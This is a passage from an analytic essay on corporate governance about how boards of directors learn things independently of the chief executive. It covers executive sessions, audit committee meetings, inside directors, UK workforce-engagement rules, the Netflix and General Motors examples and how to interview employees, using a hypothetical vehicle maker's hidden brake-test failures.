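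Suppose that, in a hundred board meetings, the directors have a serious doubt about the chief executive at five and some harmless private business, such as setting pay, at ten others. If they meet alone only when they need to, one in three of their fifteen private sessions involves a doubt about the chief executive. If they meet alone every time, only one in twenty does, so the chief executive learns almost nothing from being asked to leave. He may still learn something from the length of the session, so directors might do well to stay for the same half hour each time, even if they run out of things to discuss.

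Regularly scheduled sessions matter even more to a director with a vague doubt, because she can mention a thin presentation in passing and drop the subject if nobody else was bothered by it. If she had to request a special session, she would have to explain why, and the request itself would sound like an accusation.

By 2006 most boards in a poll by TheCorporateCounsel.net regularly met without management. Of 80 respondents, 60 (75 per cent) reported a session with every board meeting, 50 of them after the meeting and ten before it. Another seven reported sessions only when the board decided it needed one, which is the arrangement most likely to alarm a chief executive. The poll is small and old, and companies that took the subject seriously were probably more likely to answer.

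The poll did not cover the consequences of this timing. Directors who meet beforehand can agree on what to ask management that day. If they meet afterwards, they can compare their impressions of the answers, but any further question has to wait for the next meeting or a telephone call. A board could do both, though this would make the day longer.

Some newer evidence suggests that directors want more time together without management. Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026) surveyed 701 people in late 2025, nearly three quarters of them board members. When asked what would improve their board's culture, 19 per cent chose social or informal gatherings of directors without management, and 34 per cent chose challenging management more actively.

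### Whether directors speak freely

Meeting without managers removes one reason for directors to stay silent, but they may also be wary of each other. In *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues studied when outside directors (those who do not work for the company) dare to question a chief executive.

Researchers filmed seven meetings of five Australian boards, at three credit unions, a pension fund and a health insurer, and interviewed 39 of the outside directors. The film ran for more than 17 hours and included 16 disagreements with a chief executive that lasted at least a minute. At a company they call Echo, the chair disputed the chief executive's explanation of poor results. The directors argued among themselves for nearly half an hour, two of them withdrew from the discussion, and the board settled nothing. At another, which they call Bravo, a dispute over appointing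 a consultant took 24 minutes, but every director joined in and the board reached an agreement with the chief executive.

Veltrop and colleagues trace the difference largely to the chairs. The chairs of Bravo and two other boards asked directors for their views and at first held back their own. An Echo director called that board's chair "a bulldozer". The chair of the fifth board mostly stayed quiet, which worked no better.

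The second part of the study was a survey of 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. The directors rated how often they disagreed with the chief executive, how the chair led the board and how safe it felt to speak up. The chief executives rated how closely each director monitored them. Veltrop and colleagues conclude that disagreeing with the chief executive can make directors monitor less, because they expect colleagues to react badly to a contrary view. A chair who encourages directors to speak up weakens this effect.

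The ratings are a weak point because the chief executive may not notice a director who monitors closely by quietly telephoning plant managers, and may give a low score. The Dutch boards volunteered for the study in return for feedback, so they may be more open than most. Managers generally attend Dutch supervisory board meetings, except for the yearly evaluation of management, so the study is about what directors say in front of the chief executive. Neither the study nor the 2006 poll measures whether executive sessions make boards better at overseeing the chief executive.

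The study is still relevant to these sessions because the directors feared reactions from people who stay in the room. A lead director who talks over everyone could silence an executive session as thoroughly as a chief executive would. A board should therefore choose a presiding director more for the ability to get others to talk than for firmness with management. Boards that rotate the role alphabetically do not take this ability into account.

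### The same papers

The nine directors may talk freely, but they have all read the same papers, which the chief executive approved. They can discover that three of them distrust the amber square beside the brakes in those papers, but not that it stands for three failures in forty tests. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on the same source.

Board meetings held without management are useful for combining what directors have found out separately, provided at least one of them has learned something outside the boardroom. If one director has spoken to the head of engineering and another has heard complaints from a dealer, they can compare the two accounts.

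Many boards begin these meetings with little information. In the Nasdaq survey, 78 per cent of respondents saw room for improvement in their board materials, and a fifth said their board regularly met only the most senior executives. A board in that position will usually end its session by asking management for more information. The request goes to the chief executive, and the answer comes back through the same people who wrote the original materials.

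### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge urged the NYSE in August 2002 to drop its proposals on independent directors. He argued that separate meetings could set independent directors and managers against each other and lead to groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He cited his own earlier article on how groups make decisions for this, rather than evidence from such meetings.

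He argued more broadly that one set of rules cannot suit every company, because some have hard-working, honest managers who need little supervision and others already face pressure from lenders, competitors or possible buyers. He wanted the exchange to publish recommendations and let each company choose. He expected investors to pay less for the shares of companies that chose badly.

The exchange did not answer him directly, but its point about negative inference is a good reply on executive sessions. If the sessions are optional, a board that has never held one signals a problem by starting, so the boards with the most reason to meet alone will find it hardest to begin. Requiring every board to hold them removes that signal. Nasdaq's Listing Council later wrote that it, too, avoided one-size-fits-all rules where that was appropriate, yet it still required executive sessions.

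The warning about groupthink is harder to dismiss. Directors who have only the chief executive's papers and each other's impressions can talk themselves into alarm or complacency, and Bainbridge noted that outside directors generally depend on management for information. That is a reason to bring someone better informed into the session rather than abolish it.

### Private sessions with auditors and other officers

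Audit committees of companies listed on the NYSE must meet separately from time to time with management, the outside auditors and the internal auditors, who check the company's controls and risk management. According to the NYSE's manual, separate sessions may be more productive than joint ones in bringing problems to the committee's attention.

A private session with the head of internal audit gives directors full direct access to an employee below the chief executive. The rule specifies the attendee by job, so the chief executive cannot send someone more reassuring. The meeting is also routine, so holding it does not reveal what the directors suspect, as asking to speak to a particular engineer would.

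Suppose the head of internal audit has compared the coloured squares in the vehicle maker's reports with the test logs. In ten minutes alone with the committee, she can explain what the amber square stands for, which the nine directors could not have worked out in an afternoon. But she can report only what her department has examined, so if it spent the year on invoices and payroll, she will know no more about brakes than the directors do.

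In the 2006 poll, all 81 respondents said their audit committee met privately with the outside auditor at least once a year, and 66 said the same of the head of internal audit. Fewer reported such meetings with the finance chief (43), the company's top lawyer (32) or the chief compliance officer (17), who checks that the company obeys the law. Some companies probably had no chief compliance officer. The poll did not list the head of risk separately.

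The finance chief prepared the accounts, so she is a poor independent check on them, but she may be the first to know of any pressure from the chief executive to improve the figures. The compliance chief is more likely to have heard complaints from employees further down the company.

Employees who are not on the agenda can write to the directors under rules described in an SEC notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2004). Audit committees must have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting or auditing, which would not cover an engineer's concern about a brake test. NYSE companies must also publish a way for "interested parties" to contact the director who chairs the executive sessions, or the non-management directors as a group. The engineer could use that to give the directors something to discuss that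 was not in their papers.

The chief executive may still control the officers' jobs. The audit committee appoints and dismisses the outside auditor, so the chief executive cannot fire that firm for its candour. The head of internal audit lacks this protection under the NYSE's 2004 text, which has the committee discuss her department's duties, budget and staffing with the outside auditor but does not specify who hires, pays or dismisses her. The finance chief is slightly better protected, because a committee of independent directors makes recommendations on executive officers' pay. Unless the board has reserved decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal for itself, the chief executive or somebody who reports to him normally makes them.

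An officer may hold back even when she speaks to directors alone if the person she might criticise decides her bonus. The strongest remedy is for the audit committee to approve her appointment, pay and dismissal. A less demanding one is a rule that nobody may dismiss her before she has had a final private meeting with the committee. The rule would not save her job, but the directors would hear her account while they could still act on it.

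## Executives below the chief executive who sit on the board

An executive who is also a director can speak at every board meeting without waiting for an invitation. Suppose the vehicle maker's head of engineering joins the board. She gets the same papers as the other directors and can tell them that her department rated the brakes amber in its report, although the chief executive mentioned them only in an appendix. She has a vote and a director's right to inspect records, and she owes her duties as a director to the company rather than to the chief executive. He can dismiss her from her job but cannot remove her from the board on his own, though executives who leave a company usually give up their board seats too.

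An executive's board seat does not by itself give the other directors direct access to her, because the chief executive attends the same meetings and she has to leave with him when the others meet alone. To hear from her alone, one of them has to call her, or they have to ask her back into the session without him. But directors often talk to each other between meetings, so a call to her looks less like an investigation than a call to another manager would. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board in 2023.

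### Why most boards have only one employee

Executives used to hold about half the seats on large American boards. *Rise of Independent Directors* (Gordon, 2007) describes the typical board of about 1950 as consisting of senior officers, outsiders with close ties to the company (such as its banker or lawyer), and a few nominally independent people whom the chief executive had picked. Among 81 companies that survived from 1935 to 2000, the average share of inside directors fell from 49 per cent in 1950 to 16 per cent in 2000.

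Gordon gives two main reasons. First, companies increasingly aimed to maximise returns to shareholders, and executives seemed poorly placed to hold their own boss to that aim. Second, share prices became more informative as regulators demanded more disclosure, so outside directors could judge a chief executive by the company's share price and needed less private information. This argument is reasonable for strategy, but a share price cannot reflect problems known only to the engineering department, such as three failed brake tests.

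After Enron's collapse, the stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A board of eleven could still include five executives, but many companies removed every employee except the chief executive from their boards, leaving what researchers call a lone-insider board. *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (Faleye, 2015) reports that the share of such boards in a sample of large and medium-sized American companies rose from 36 per cent in 1998 to 70 per cent in 2011. The biggest two-year jump, from 43 to 53 per cent, came between 2001 and 2003.

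Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025) reports that the chief executive is the only director who is not independent on 65 per cent of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from 61 per cent in 2015. The chief executive must be the only employee on at least that share of boards, because some directors who are not independent, such as a founder's relative, do not work for the company.

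Some chief executives probably wanted to be the only executive on the board. *The Structural Elaboration of Board Independence* (Joseph, Ocasio and McDonnell, 2014) followed 250 of the largest American companies over 27 years. Boards with the chief executive as the only insider were more likely to appear where he had more formal power and more control of the agenda, and where more of the insiders had been there before him and so presumably owed him the least. Mitchell's *Structural Holes, CEOs, and Informational Monopolies* also links more independent boards to more powerful chief executives, who gain from being the main connection between the directors and the company.

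### Profits and company value

Faleye used data on 2,900 companies from 1998 to 2011 to test whether lone-insider boards do worse. His first measure was return on assets, which is a year's operating income after depreciation divided by the company's total assets at the start of the year. The other was Tobin's *q*, which compares a company's value with the assets on its books:

*q* = (market value of ordinary shares + book value of preferred shares and long-term debt) / book value of assets

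Return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower at companies with lone-insider boards. The average was 9.7 per cent, so a company with $1 billion of assets would earn about $89 million a year instead of $97 million. Tobin's *q* was lower by 0.061, or 4.2 per cent of its average. Profits were no more or less volatile.

These figures allow for industry, year, company size, debt, investment, research spending and several features of the board and the chief executive, including the proportion of independent directors. The result is therefore about having no other executive on the board, rather than independence in general.

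Poor results could also cause a change of board, if unhappy shareholders demand more outsiders. Faleye found little sign of this. Companies that later removed their other executives from their boards had earned an average return of 11.0 per cent over the preceding years, against 11.3 per cent at companies that kept them, a difference that could easily be chance. He then repeated the comparison in several ways. The table shows the estimated effect of a lone-insider board, followed in brackets by the *p*-value, the probability of an estimate at least that large if the board had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

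| Comparison | Return on assets, percentage points | Tobin's *q* |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −0.78 (0.003) | −0.061 (0.009) |
| The same company over time | −0.64 (0.004) | −0.045 (0.042) |
| Results three years later | −0.57 (0.056) | −0.022 (0.384) |
| Companies with strong earlier results | −1.33 (0.095) | −0.160 (0.050) |
| Companies that the 2002 reforms forced to change | −3.32 (0.047), in the yearly change | −0.006 (0.966) |
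| Two-stage estimate | −2.95 (0.093) | No estimate |

Faleye identified 184 companies that had to add independent directors under the 2002 reforms. Some of them removed every executive but the chief executive from the board, while others did not. The companies themselves chose between these options, perhaps for reasons connected with their prospects, which weakens the comparison as a natural experiment. The estimated effect is also about a third of the average return on assets, which seems too large for the loss of one or two directors.

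The two-stage estimate first predicts each company's type of board from how common lone-insider boards were the year before among companies of similar size in the same industry. It then compares profits across the predicted board types. This works only if the other companies' boards are unrelated to the company's profits except through its own board type, but companies in the same industry often have good and bad years together.

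Faleye also matched 144 companies that switched to a lone-insider board with similar companies that never did, and again found lower returns. Together, the tests make it fairly likely that lone-insider boards reduce profits somewhat, but the estimates of how much vary widely. The evidence on Tobin's *q* is weaker because the effect nearly disappears in two of the tests.

To test whether missing information was the reason, Faleye separated out companies with simpler businesses whose projects outsiders find hard to check, such as those that spend heavily on research. Lone-insider boards were associated with a return 0.88 points lower at these companies and 0.47 points lower at the rest. The difference is in the direction he predicted but could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.467). The corresponding difference for Tobin's *q* was larger and less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.063).

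A board may not need many executives to avoid the problem, since companies with one executive director besides the chief executive performed no worse than those with more.

### Pay and misconduct

*Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) also used a two-stage method to study companies in the broader S&P 1500 index. Posner (2017), writing for the law firm Cooley, reports that chief executives who were the only executive on their board received about $4.6 million a year more than factors such as company size and performance would predict. The pay gap between the chief executive and the next four highest-paid executives averaged $7.39 million at these companies, compared with $4.4 million at others. Companies with only one executive on the board also had profits about 10 per cent lower, and financial misconduct was 27 per cent more likely at them.

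Zorn and colleagues argue that executives on the board can tell the other directors who deserves credit for a good year, whereas a chief executive who is the only insider can claim all of it. That could explain the excess pay. A simpler possible explanation for the wider gap between executives is that those with board seats push for higher pay for themselves.

If 4 in 100 companies with several insiders on the board had a case of misconduct, a 27 per cent increase would mean about 5 in 100 companies with a lone insider. Most lone-insider boards would have no known case, so the type of board is a poor guide to whether a particular chief executive is honest.

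Close attention from stock analysts and large investors reduced the excess pay and the shortfall in performance, but not the misconduct. This suggests a limit to Gordon's argument that market information can replace what insiders know. Analysts can see a chief executive's pay and a company's profits, but they would struggle to detect falsified sales figures.

### A chief executive who deceives the board

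These studies do not record what directors knew, and their measures are unreliable when a chief executive is deceiving the board. Return on assets is calculated from the company's own accounts, so a chief executive who invents sales raises the reported return. The deceived board then appears effective until someone discovers the fraud.

Zorn and colleagues counted misconduct when a company announced that investors could no longer rely on its earlier accounts and the correction was material. The count therefore rises when an executive director exposes a false figure, so a lower count on boards with several executives might mean either that their accounts were more honest or that they hid false figures better. Concealing a failed brake test would probably not appear in the data, because it need not involve false accounts.

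A domineering chief executive could also cause both the lone-insider board and the misconduct, which would fit Joseph and colleagues' findings. If so, putting the head of engineering on the board might achieve little, because he would dominate her as well. The correlations are a fair reason for a typical board to include another executive, but directors who already doubt the chief executive cannot use them to predict whether that person will speak up. They have to consider what that person would gain or lose by speaking up.

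### Competing for the top job

An executive who hopes to become chief executive has a reason to impress the directors who will make the choice. Raheja (2005) built a model of the board on this idea in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*. In the model, inside directors know more than outside directors about which of the company's projects are good. The outside directors can use their choice of the next chief executive to reward insiders for revealing what they know. A chief executive who favours a bad project therefore risks having a colleague expose it.

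The best board in the model balances giving insiders a strong incentive to speak, keeping the outsiders few enough to coordinate, and ensuring that the outsiders can reject bad projects. If the chief executive is the only insider on the board, there is no other insider to reward for speaking.

A simple calculation, which is not Raheja's own, shows when the incentive is strong enough. Let *p* be the chance that the outside directors act on what the head of engineering tells them, and *s* the chance that she then gets the top job. Let *V* be what the job is worth to her, and *F* what she loses if the directors do nothing and the chief executive stays. She speaks when

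*p* × *s* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If *V* is 100, *F* is 60 and she has an even chance of succeeding him, she speaks only if she thinks the directors are at least 55 per cent likely to act. If the board usually hires from outside and her chance of the job is one in ten, she needs to be about 86 per cent sure that they will act. A finance chief close to retirement may not have the prospect of promotion as an incentive, though she also has less to lose.

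An executive director's ambition to become chief executive also makes her a less reliable witness, because she gains if the chief executive is removed. She might present three failures in forty tests as a cover-up when he had not read the appendix that reported them. Directors can guard against this by asking her for evidence they can check, such as the test logs.

Faleye's results cast some doubt on how well boards judge the executives who serve on them. Internally promoted chief executives who had already served on the board did better than those who had not, but only in their first two years. He concludes that board service taught them the job rather than helping directors choose better people. But a lasting difference might have been hard to detect, because boards may have dismissed the weakest appointees by the end of that period.

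### Dependence on the chief executive

The case against relying on executive directors is that they owe their jobs and much of their pay to the chief executive, whom they would have to contradict. Zorn and colleagues, who favour having more executive directors, accept that these directors' rewards depend on the chief executive's support. A board seat gives an executive a better opportunity to speak, but it does not remove the fear of retaliation. Executives rarely seem to revolt openly against their boss. At Enron, the vice-president Sherron Watkins, who was not a director, took her worries about the accounts to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, rather than to the outside directors.

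Executives may also withhold information for reasons of their own, even if they don't fear the chief executive. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models a board on which insiders and outsiders each know something useful about a decision, such as how much to invest, and the insiders want to spend more than is best for shareholders. If the right budget for a new factory is $100 million and the head of engineering would like $120 million, she has a reason to exaggerate what it needs. The outside directors expect this and discount her figures, so some of what she knows never reaches them. When the insiders' knowledge is important enough and their bias small enough, shareholders do better if the insiders decide.

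Executives whom other companies want may be more willing to speak up, because they depend less on their own chief executive. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* found that companies whose inside directors also sat on other companies' boards performed better and overstated their earnings less often. But the executives of successful, honest companies probably get more invitations to join other boards, which would produce the same pattern.

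Zorn and colleagues advise companies to choose executive directors for their candour and willingness to ask hard questions rather than for their job titles. The independent directors would have to make that choice themselves, because a chief executive with something to hide would recommend someone loyal.

Some countries avoid this problem by letting employees elect directors. In Germany, staff at companies with more than 2,000 employees generally choose half of the supervisory board, on which the chief executive does not sit. These directors owe their seats to their colleagues, and one who works near the test bench might hear about a problem with the brakes before the head of engineering does. But they may know little about other parts of the company, and they have a bias of their own when the board is deciding whether to close a plant. Managers who expect them to tell staff about such plans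 may also share less with the whole board.

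## Director interviews with staff and visits to the workplace

Directors can learn what employees know by asking them, even without an employee on the board. The simplest way is to talk over lunch or by telephone. Directors can also visit plants and offices, sit in on management meetings, or open a formal inquiry in which they or outside lawyers question staff. An inquiry can cover more people and documents than an informal conversation, but the chief executive is far more likely to notice it.

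### Informal conversations

A director of the vehicle maker who sits next to the head of engineering at a dinner can ask her how work on the brakes is going. She hasn't prepared an answer, and neither of them has to explain why they spoke. He will rarely meet a test engineer this way, because companies mostly invite senior people to board dinners.

Directors may also call the wrong people. *High Performance Boards* (Manzoni, Strebel and Barsoux, 2015) describes how Phil Knight, the founder and chairman of Nike, lost faith in Bill Perez, the chief executive he had brought in from outside. As the two men talked less, Knight talked more to his former lieutenants, who now worked for Perez. Perez complained that this confused them and frustrated him. He lasted a year, although Nike's financial results stayed strong. The lieutenants were used to Knight's way of running the company, so they were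 poorly placed to correct his view of Perez, who ran it differently. A director who wants to test a doubt about the chief executive should call at least one person who has no reason to share that doubt.

Some boards wait too long to talk to the chief executive's staff. Manzoni and colleagues describe an unnamed company where several well-regarded executives left over the years, and the chief executive always had a good explanation. After he announced his retirement, directors interviewed the internal candidates for his job and learned that he bullied and micromanaged his staff, and overpaid them so they would stay. The directors could have called one of the departed executives years earlier. They could also have talked to each possible successor once a year, which any board can justify as succession planning, though the candidates might have said less while he was still their boss.

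### Workplace visits

A director who visits the vehicle maker's test centre can look at the brake rig and talk to the people who run it. But the chief executive's office usually proposes the site and the date. The site manager then has three weeks to tidy up, choose a few articulate engineers and plan a route that ends at the new paint shop, and she accompanies the director all morning. The director may not hear about the brakes even if everyone he meets answers truthfully.

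A director's chance of seeing a troubled site depends on how the sites are chosen. Suppose a company has forty sites, four of them in serious trouble, and a director visits three a year. If he picks them at random, he has about a 28 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the four. If the chief executive leaves those four off the list, the director will see none of them. He can improve his chances much further by choosing sites with many accidents, complaints or resignations, if he can get those figures.

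A director can make a visit harder to stage by giving short notice, asking to meet whoever is on shift, and spending an hour with them without their managers. Returning to the same site a year later also helps, because the director can check whether promised repairs were made. Manzoni and colleagues advise boards to agree on visits and access to senior managers at the start of a chief executive's tenure, when these are less likely to look like a threat.

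### The British rule

Since 2019, Provision 5 of the UK Corporate Governance Code has called on the boards of listed companies to keep in contact with ordinary employees through at least one of three methods: a director from the workforce, a formal advisory panel of employees, or a designated non-executive director (a board member from outside management who is responsible for hearing from staff). A board that uses none of these has to explain what it does instead and why that works.

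*Workforce Engagement Report* (Rees and Briône, 2021), a study for the regulator that issues the code, examined 280 large companies with at least 50 employees. In response to the code, 112 appointed a designated director, 33 set up a panel, 45 did both, and one put a worker on its board. The other 89 relied on existing or alternative arrangements.

Rees and Briône also surveyed 70 companies, about 43 of which had a designated director. The table shows how those directors consulted staff. The last column is inferred from each method and is not a survey result.

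| Method | Share of companies | Who can filter what the director hears |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | 84% | Whoever plans the visit |
| Reading staff survey results | 81% | Whoever writes the questions and the summary |
| Asking the personnel department | 65% | The personnel department |
| Meeting a staff forum or panel | 60% | Whoever chooses its members |
| Holding their own meetings with frontline staff | 53% | Whoever sends the invitations |
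| Asking line managers | 16% | The line managers |
| Meeting union representatives | 16% | The union |

Nearly half of these directors held no meetings of their own with frontline staff. Some companies' lists of what their director had done reminded Rees and Briône of "a visiting dignitary touring the firm". The director often did not report the results to the board. At companies with a designated director, the chief executive took the lead in presenting workforce issues in 40 per cent of cases and the director in only 28 per cent.

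Only 6 per cent of the companies surveyed felt their method had significantly improved the board's decisions. Another 71 per cent saw minor improvements and 23 per cent saw none. The companies rated themselves, so the ratings are more likely to be generous than harsh, though many of the arrangements were only a year or two old. Several people told Rees and Briône that the designated director had raised little that executives did not already know. That could mean management was keeping the board well informed, or that the director was hearing from the same sources as management.

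Of the companies with panels, 42 per cent said the code had significantly improved their contact with the workforce, compared with 10 per cent of those with a designated director. A panel meets regularly, and its members can confer before they speak. But managers often help to choose the members. At one company, nearly 10,000 employees applied for 12 seats. The personnel director drew up a shortlist of four for each seat, and the chief executive, the chair and the designated director made the final choice. This gave both the personnel director and the chief executive a chance to exclude employees known for asking awkward questions.

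A few companies gave their director more freedom. One director attends the meetings of a European works council, a body of elected staff representatives from several countries, and talks to the representatives outside the meetings with no managers present. Another company sent its director to two sites that were going through a difficult transition. Managers chose those sites too, but they would have chosen others if they had wanted to hide their problems.

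Even a well-run panel is a weak way for directors to learn about a safety problem such as faulty brakes. Boards mostly used these methods to hear about subjects such as training, diversity and working from home, and one designated director did not let the panel discuss pay. A test engineer with a safety concern would have to raise it in front of colleagues at a meeting about something else.

A revised code has applied since January 2025, according to the regulator's web page, FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024). The code keeps the three methods, as Corpgro Newspad's *Comply or Add Value* reports, and calls for companies to say more about results. FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) found some good examples of companies explaining what their contact with staff had led to.

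### Sitting in on management meetings

Directors at Netflix, the video streaming company, can watch managers discuss the business among themselves. Larcker and Tayan (2018) report in *Netflix Approach to Governance* that one director attended the monthly meeting of the top seven executives, one or two attended the quarterly meeting of the top 90, and two to four attended the two-day quarterly meeting of the top 500. They went voluntarily and did not join in. Reed Hastings, the founder and chief executive, explained, "I don't want the management meeting to be any different because they're there." Afterwards the directors could put questions to him or to other executives, and tell the rest of the board what they had learned.

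The monthly meeting was Hastings's own staff meeting, so attending it was not direct access, though a private talk with an executive afterwards would be. A director still learns something there that a board presentation would not reveal, because the executives are talking to each other. At the vehicle maker, the director might hear the head of engineering mention the brakes in passing and notice that the chief executive changed the subject. If the head of engineering decided to wait for the fix and said nothing, the director would learn no more than he did from the board papers.

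Netflix also replaced the usual slides for directors with a memo of about 30 pages. The top 90 executives helped to write it and received the same text as the board. Directors could follow links from the memo into the company's internal files and question the author of each section. A chief executive would find it risky to mislead a board in such a memo, because executives who knew the facts would read it too. The head of engineering, for example, would see a false claim that the brakes were fixed.

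Larcker and Tayan interviewed Hastings, some of his executives and seven outside directors, who were overwhelmingly positive. One director thought the board would have been much slower to approve heavy spending on programmes without such an open view of the company. But this shows that the directors trusted management, as Hastings wanted. He had first invited them to meetings so that they would know the company well enough not to sell it too cheaply. Such trust is good only if management deserves it, and Netflix made at least one serious mistake under this system or an early version of it, when it tried to split off its DVD business as Qwikster. Its shares fell 19 per cent on the news and by as much as 70 per cent over the following year before they recovered. Larcker and Tayan leave open whether the practices improve decisions, and some of the directors doubted that an older company could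 copy them.

At Xerox, the chairman, Paul Allaire, did harm by sitting in on the top management meetings of a new chief executive, Rick Thoman, even though he kept his promise not to speak. Manzoni and colleagues report that one executive remembered everybody looking at Allaire while Thoman talked. Thoman never gained the full confidence of his managers and lost his job after 13 months, though he may also have failed for other reasons. Hastings, by contrast, had founded Netflix and had invited the directors himself, so nobody was likely to take their presence as a sign that he was on trial.

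### General Motors in 1992

The outside directors of General Motors sent one of their own to question managers. The company had lost $6.5 billion in two years, according to TIME's *Big Recall at GM*, and its directors were used to knowing little about why. Dobrzynski, in *Jack and John 2 for the Road at GM*, quotes a director who asked how the company's profit compared with Ford's and waited nine months for an answer while Roger Smith was chairman and chief executive. Smith retired in 1990, and Robert Stempel succeeded him in both posts.

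Accounts differ on whether Stempel misinformed the board. According to Fortune's *John Smale* (2011), Stempel and the company's president, Lloyd Reuss, gave directors figures on quality and customer satisfaction that were more favourable than the facts. Dobrzynski writes that Stempel did not withhold data, but that the company was so badly organised that he could not find all its problems himself. Either way, the directors had good reason to talk to other managers, who might tell them about problems that Stempel had played down or did not know about.

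The other directors asked John Smale, a retired chairman of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, to lead the fact-finding. He had been on the General Motors board since 1982. Over a few weeks he gathered information from about two dozen top executives around the company, and in March 1992 he reported to the board. Taylor's (2011) obituary of Stempel, *通用汽车陨落CEO的背运生涯*, lists the findings: high costs, poor quality, factories running well below capacity, slowness in getting cars to market, and the need for a sweeping reorganisation.

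Stempel responded slowly and would not dismiss Reuss, although the board wanted him to. In April the directors demoted Reuss and the finance chief, Robert O'Connell, and made Smale chairman of the board's executive committee, a job that only inside directors had held before. Smale publicly declared the board's full confidence in Stempel, who resigned in October. In November Smale became chairman and John F. Smith, who had run the profitable foreign operations, became chief executive.

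The board's backing probably helped Smale a good deal. An executive could hardly refuse to see someone the whole board had sent, and with two dozen people talking, none of them stood out as the informer. The subject also helped, because the losses had been in the newspapers and a manager who admitted that costs were too high gave away no secret and accused nobody of lying. Telling Smale that Stempel had deceived the board would have been much riskier.

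The effect of the interviews is harder to judge. Outside directors had been complaining since late 1991, and they might have acted on the losses alone. Even with Smale's report, they took seven months to replace Stempel. But Smale had protested little in ten years of board meetings, and Dobrzynski attributes Smale's change of attitude partly to what he found in his investigation.

Contact with managers then became routine. As chairman, Smale could talk to anyone at the company. He told Smith his plans beforehand, and Smith sometimes suggested a plant for him to look at. The board moved its meetings from New York to the company's Technical Center near Detroit, where directors sometimes walked over to the research buildings after a morning session. Quality became the first agenda item at every meeting. Harry Pearce, an executive who sat on the board, recalled that directors used to receive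 the quality reports only when the reports were good.

Dobrzynski credited the company's improvement by 1995 more to the recovering car market and management's own measures than to the board. Fortune concluded that Smale and Smith never solved the problem of too many brands, employees and dealers, and some of Smale's marketing ideas produced unpopular cars. Talking to two dozen executives helped the directors see that they needed a new chief executive, but they still had to decide what he should do.

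### The steps of an interview

Suppose the vehicle maker's board asks two independent directors to find out what happened in the brake trials and when the chief executive heard about it. The directors should draw up the list of interviewees themselves, beginning with the people who signed the test log and those who passed the result upward. They can ask each person who else to interview. The list should include someone who has left the company and someone likely to defend the chief executive, because interviewing only known critics would produce a predictable answer.

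The directors also have to decide whether to tell the chief executive before they start. If the question is about him, they may prefer not to, but they should not expect to keep the interviews secret from him for long. If each interviewee has a 5 per cent chance of telling him, he has a 23 per cent chance of finding out by the end of the first five interviews and a 71 per cent chance by the end of all 24. The directors should therefore collect the test logs before they talk to anyone, and interview the most important witnesses in the first day or two.

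Two directors are better than one at an interview, because one can listen while the other takes notes, and either can correct the other's memory. A panel of five would look like a tribunal. The employee's manager should not attend. The employee may want a colleague or her own lawyer present, particularly if she might be at fault, and the directors lose little by agreeing.

Directors cannot honestly promise complete secrecy to an engineer who talks to them. They may have to tell the other directors what she said, a court may order the company to produce their notes, and the chief executive may work out the source from the details. They can promise not to give him her name unless they have to, to warn her first if they do, and to treat any punishment for talking to them as a matter for the board. If they promise more and break their word, other engineers will hear about it and may be less willing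 to talk.

Directors should start by asking the employee about her work and move gradually towards their concern. "Take us through the trials" is a better opening than "Did the chief executive hide the failures?", which tells her what the directors suspect and may frighten her or prompt her to agree. They can then ask what she saw herself, what she heard from others, whom she told and when, and which documents would confirm it. If they ask everyone the same main questions, they can compare the answers. They should not pass on what earlier witnesses said, because later ones may repeat it.

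One of the directors should write up each interview the same day, keeping what the employee said separate from the directors' opinions of it. A specific record such as "She reported three failures on 4 March" will still be useful in a year, whereas the director may only be embarrassed by having written "seemed evasive". If the chief executive's staff can read files on the company's computers, the directors should store the notes elsewhere.

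The chief executive should answer after the directors have the documents and the main accounts of what happened, but before they tell the board what they think. He needs enough detail to reply properly, such as the date a report reached his office. If he says he ordered a repair on 6 March, the directors have to check, so they need to leave time for that after his interview.

### Formal inquiries and the lawyers' warning

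A board that suspects lawbreaking or expects to end up in court will usually set up a formal inquiry. It appoints a committee of independent directors, gives it a written task and a budget, and lets it hire a law firm, as OpenAI's board did after its crisis in 2023. The lawyers order the company to preserve its records, search emails and then question staff. They can confront a manager with messages he wrote, while a director who talks to him over lunch has to rely on what he remembers.

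Lawyers normally begin each interview by warning the employee that they represent the company, or the committee that hired them, and not her. Attorney-client privilege protects the conversation from outsiders, but the privilege belongs to the company or committee, which can later give her statements to a regulator or prosecutor without her consent, even if they harm her.

Without the warning, she might reasonably think the friendly lawyer represents her. She might admit that she threw away two bad readings, believing that nobody else would know. She could then claim that the privilege was hers as well and try to stop the company from using what she said. The lawyers might have to withdraw, because they would appear to have two clients with opposing interests. The warning probably also makes her more careful, which is a good reason for directors to have ordinary conversations with staff before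 they need lawyers. A director who interviews her without a lawyer should also make clear that he doesn't represent her.

The choice of law firm affects how far employees and directors can trust the result, because the company's usual firm may depend on the chief executive for its next assignment. *The Sisyphean Task of Activating Boards of Directors*, published in strategy+business, recounts that General Motors' board had retained its own outside lawyer, Ira Millstein, since 1985. The board therefore did not have to rely on management's lawyers for advice in 1992.

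The wording of the task matters as much. If the committee asks whether anybody broke the law, the lawyers may correctly report that nobody did, even though the brakes still fail three times in forty. The independent directors should write the question themselves, because a chief executive who cannot stop an inquiry may still try to narrow it.

### Answers that directors cannot judge

A director may learn little from even a candid engineer if he doesn't understand what she tells him. She might explain that the three failures came from a timing error between two sensors and that new software removes it. A director who is a retired banker cannot tell whether the software fully fixes the problem or she only hopes it does, and a confident speaker may impress him more than a careful one.

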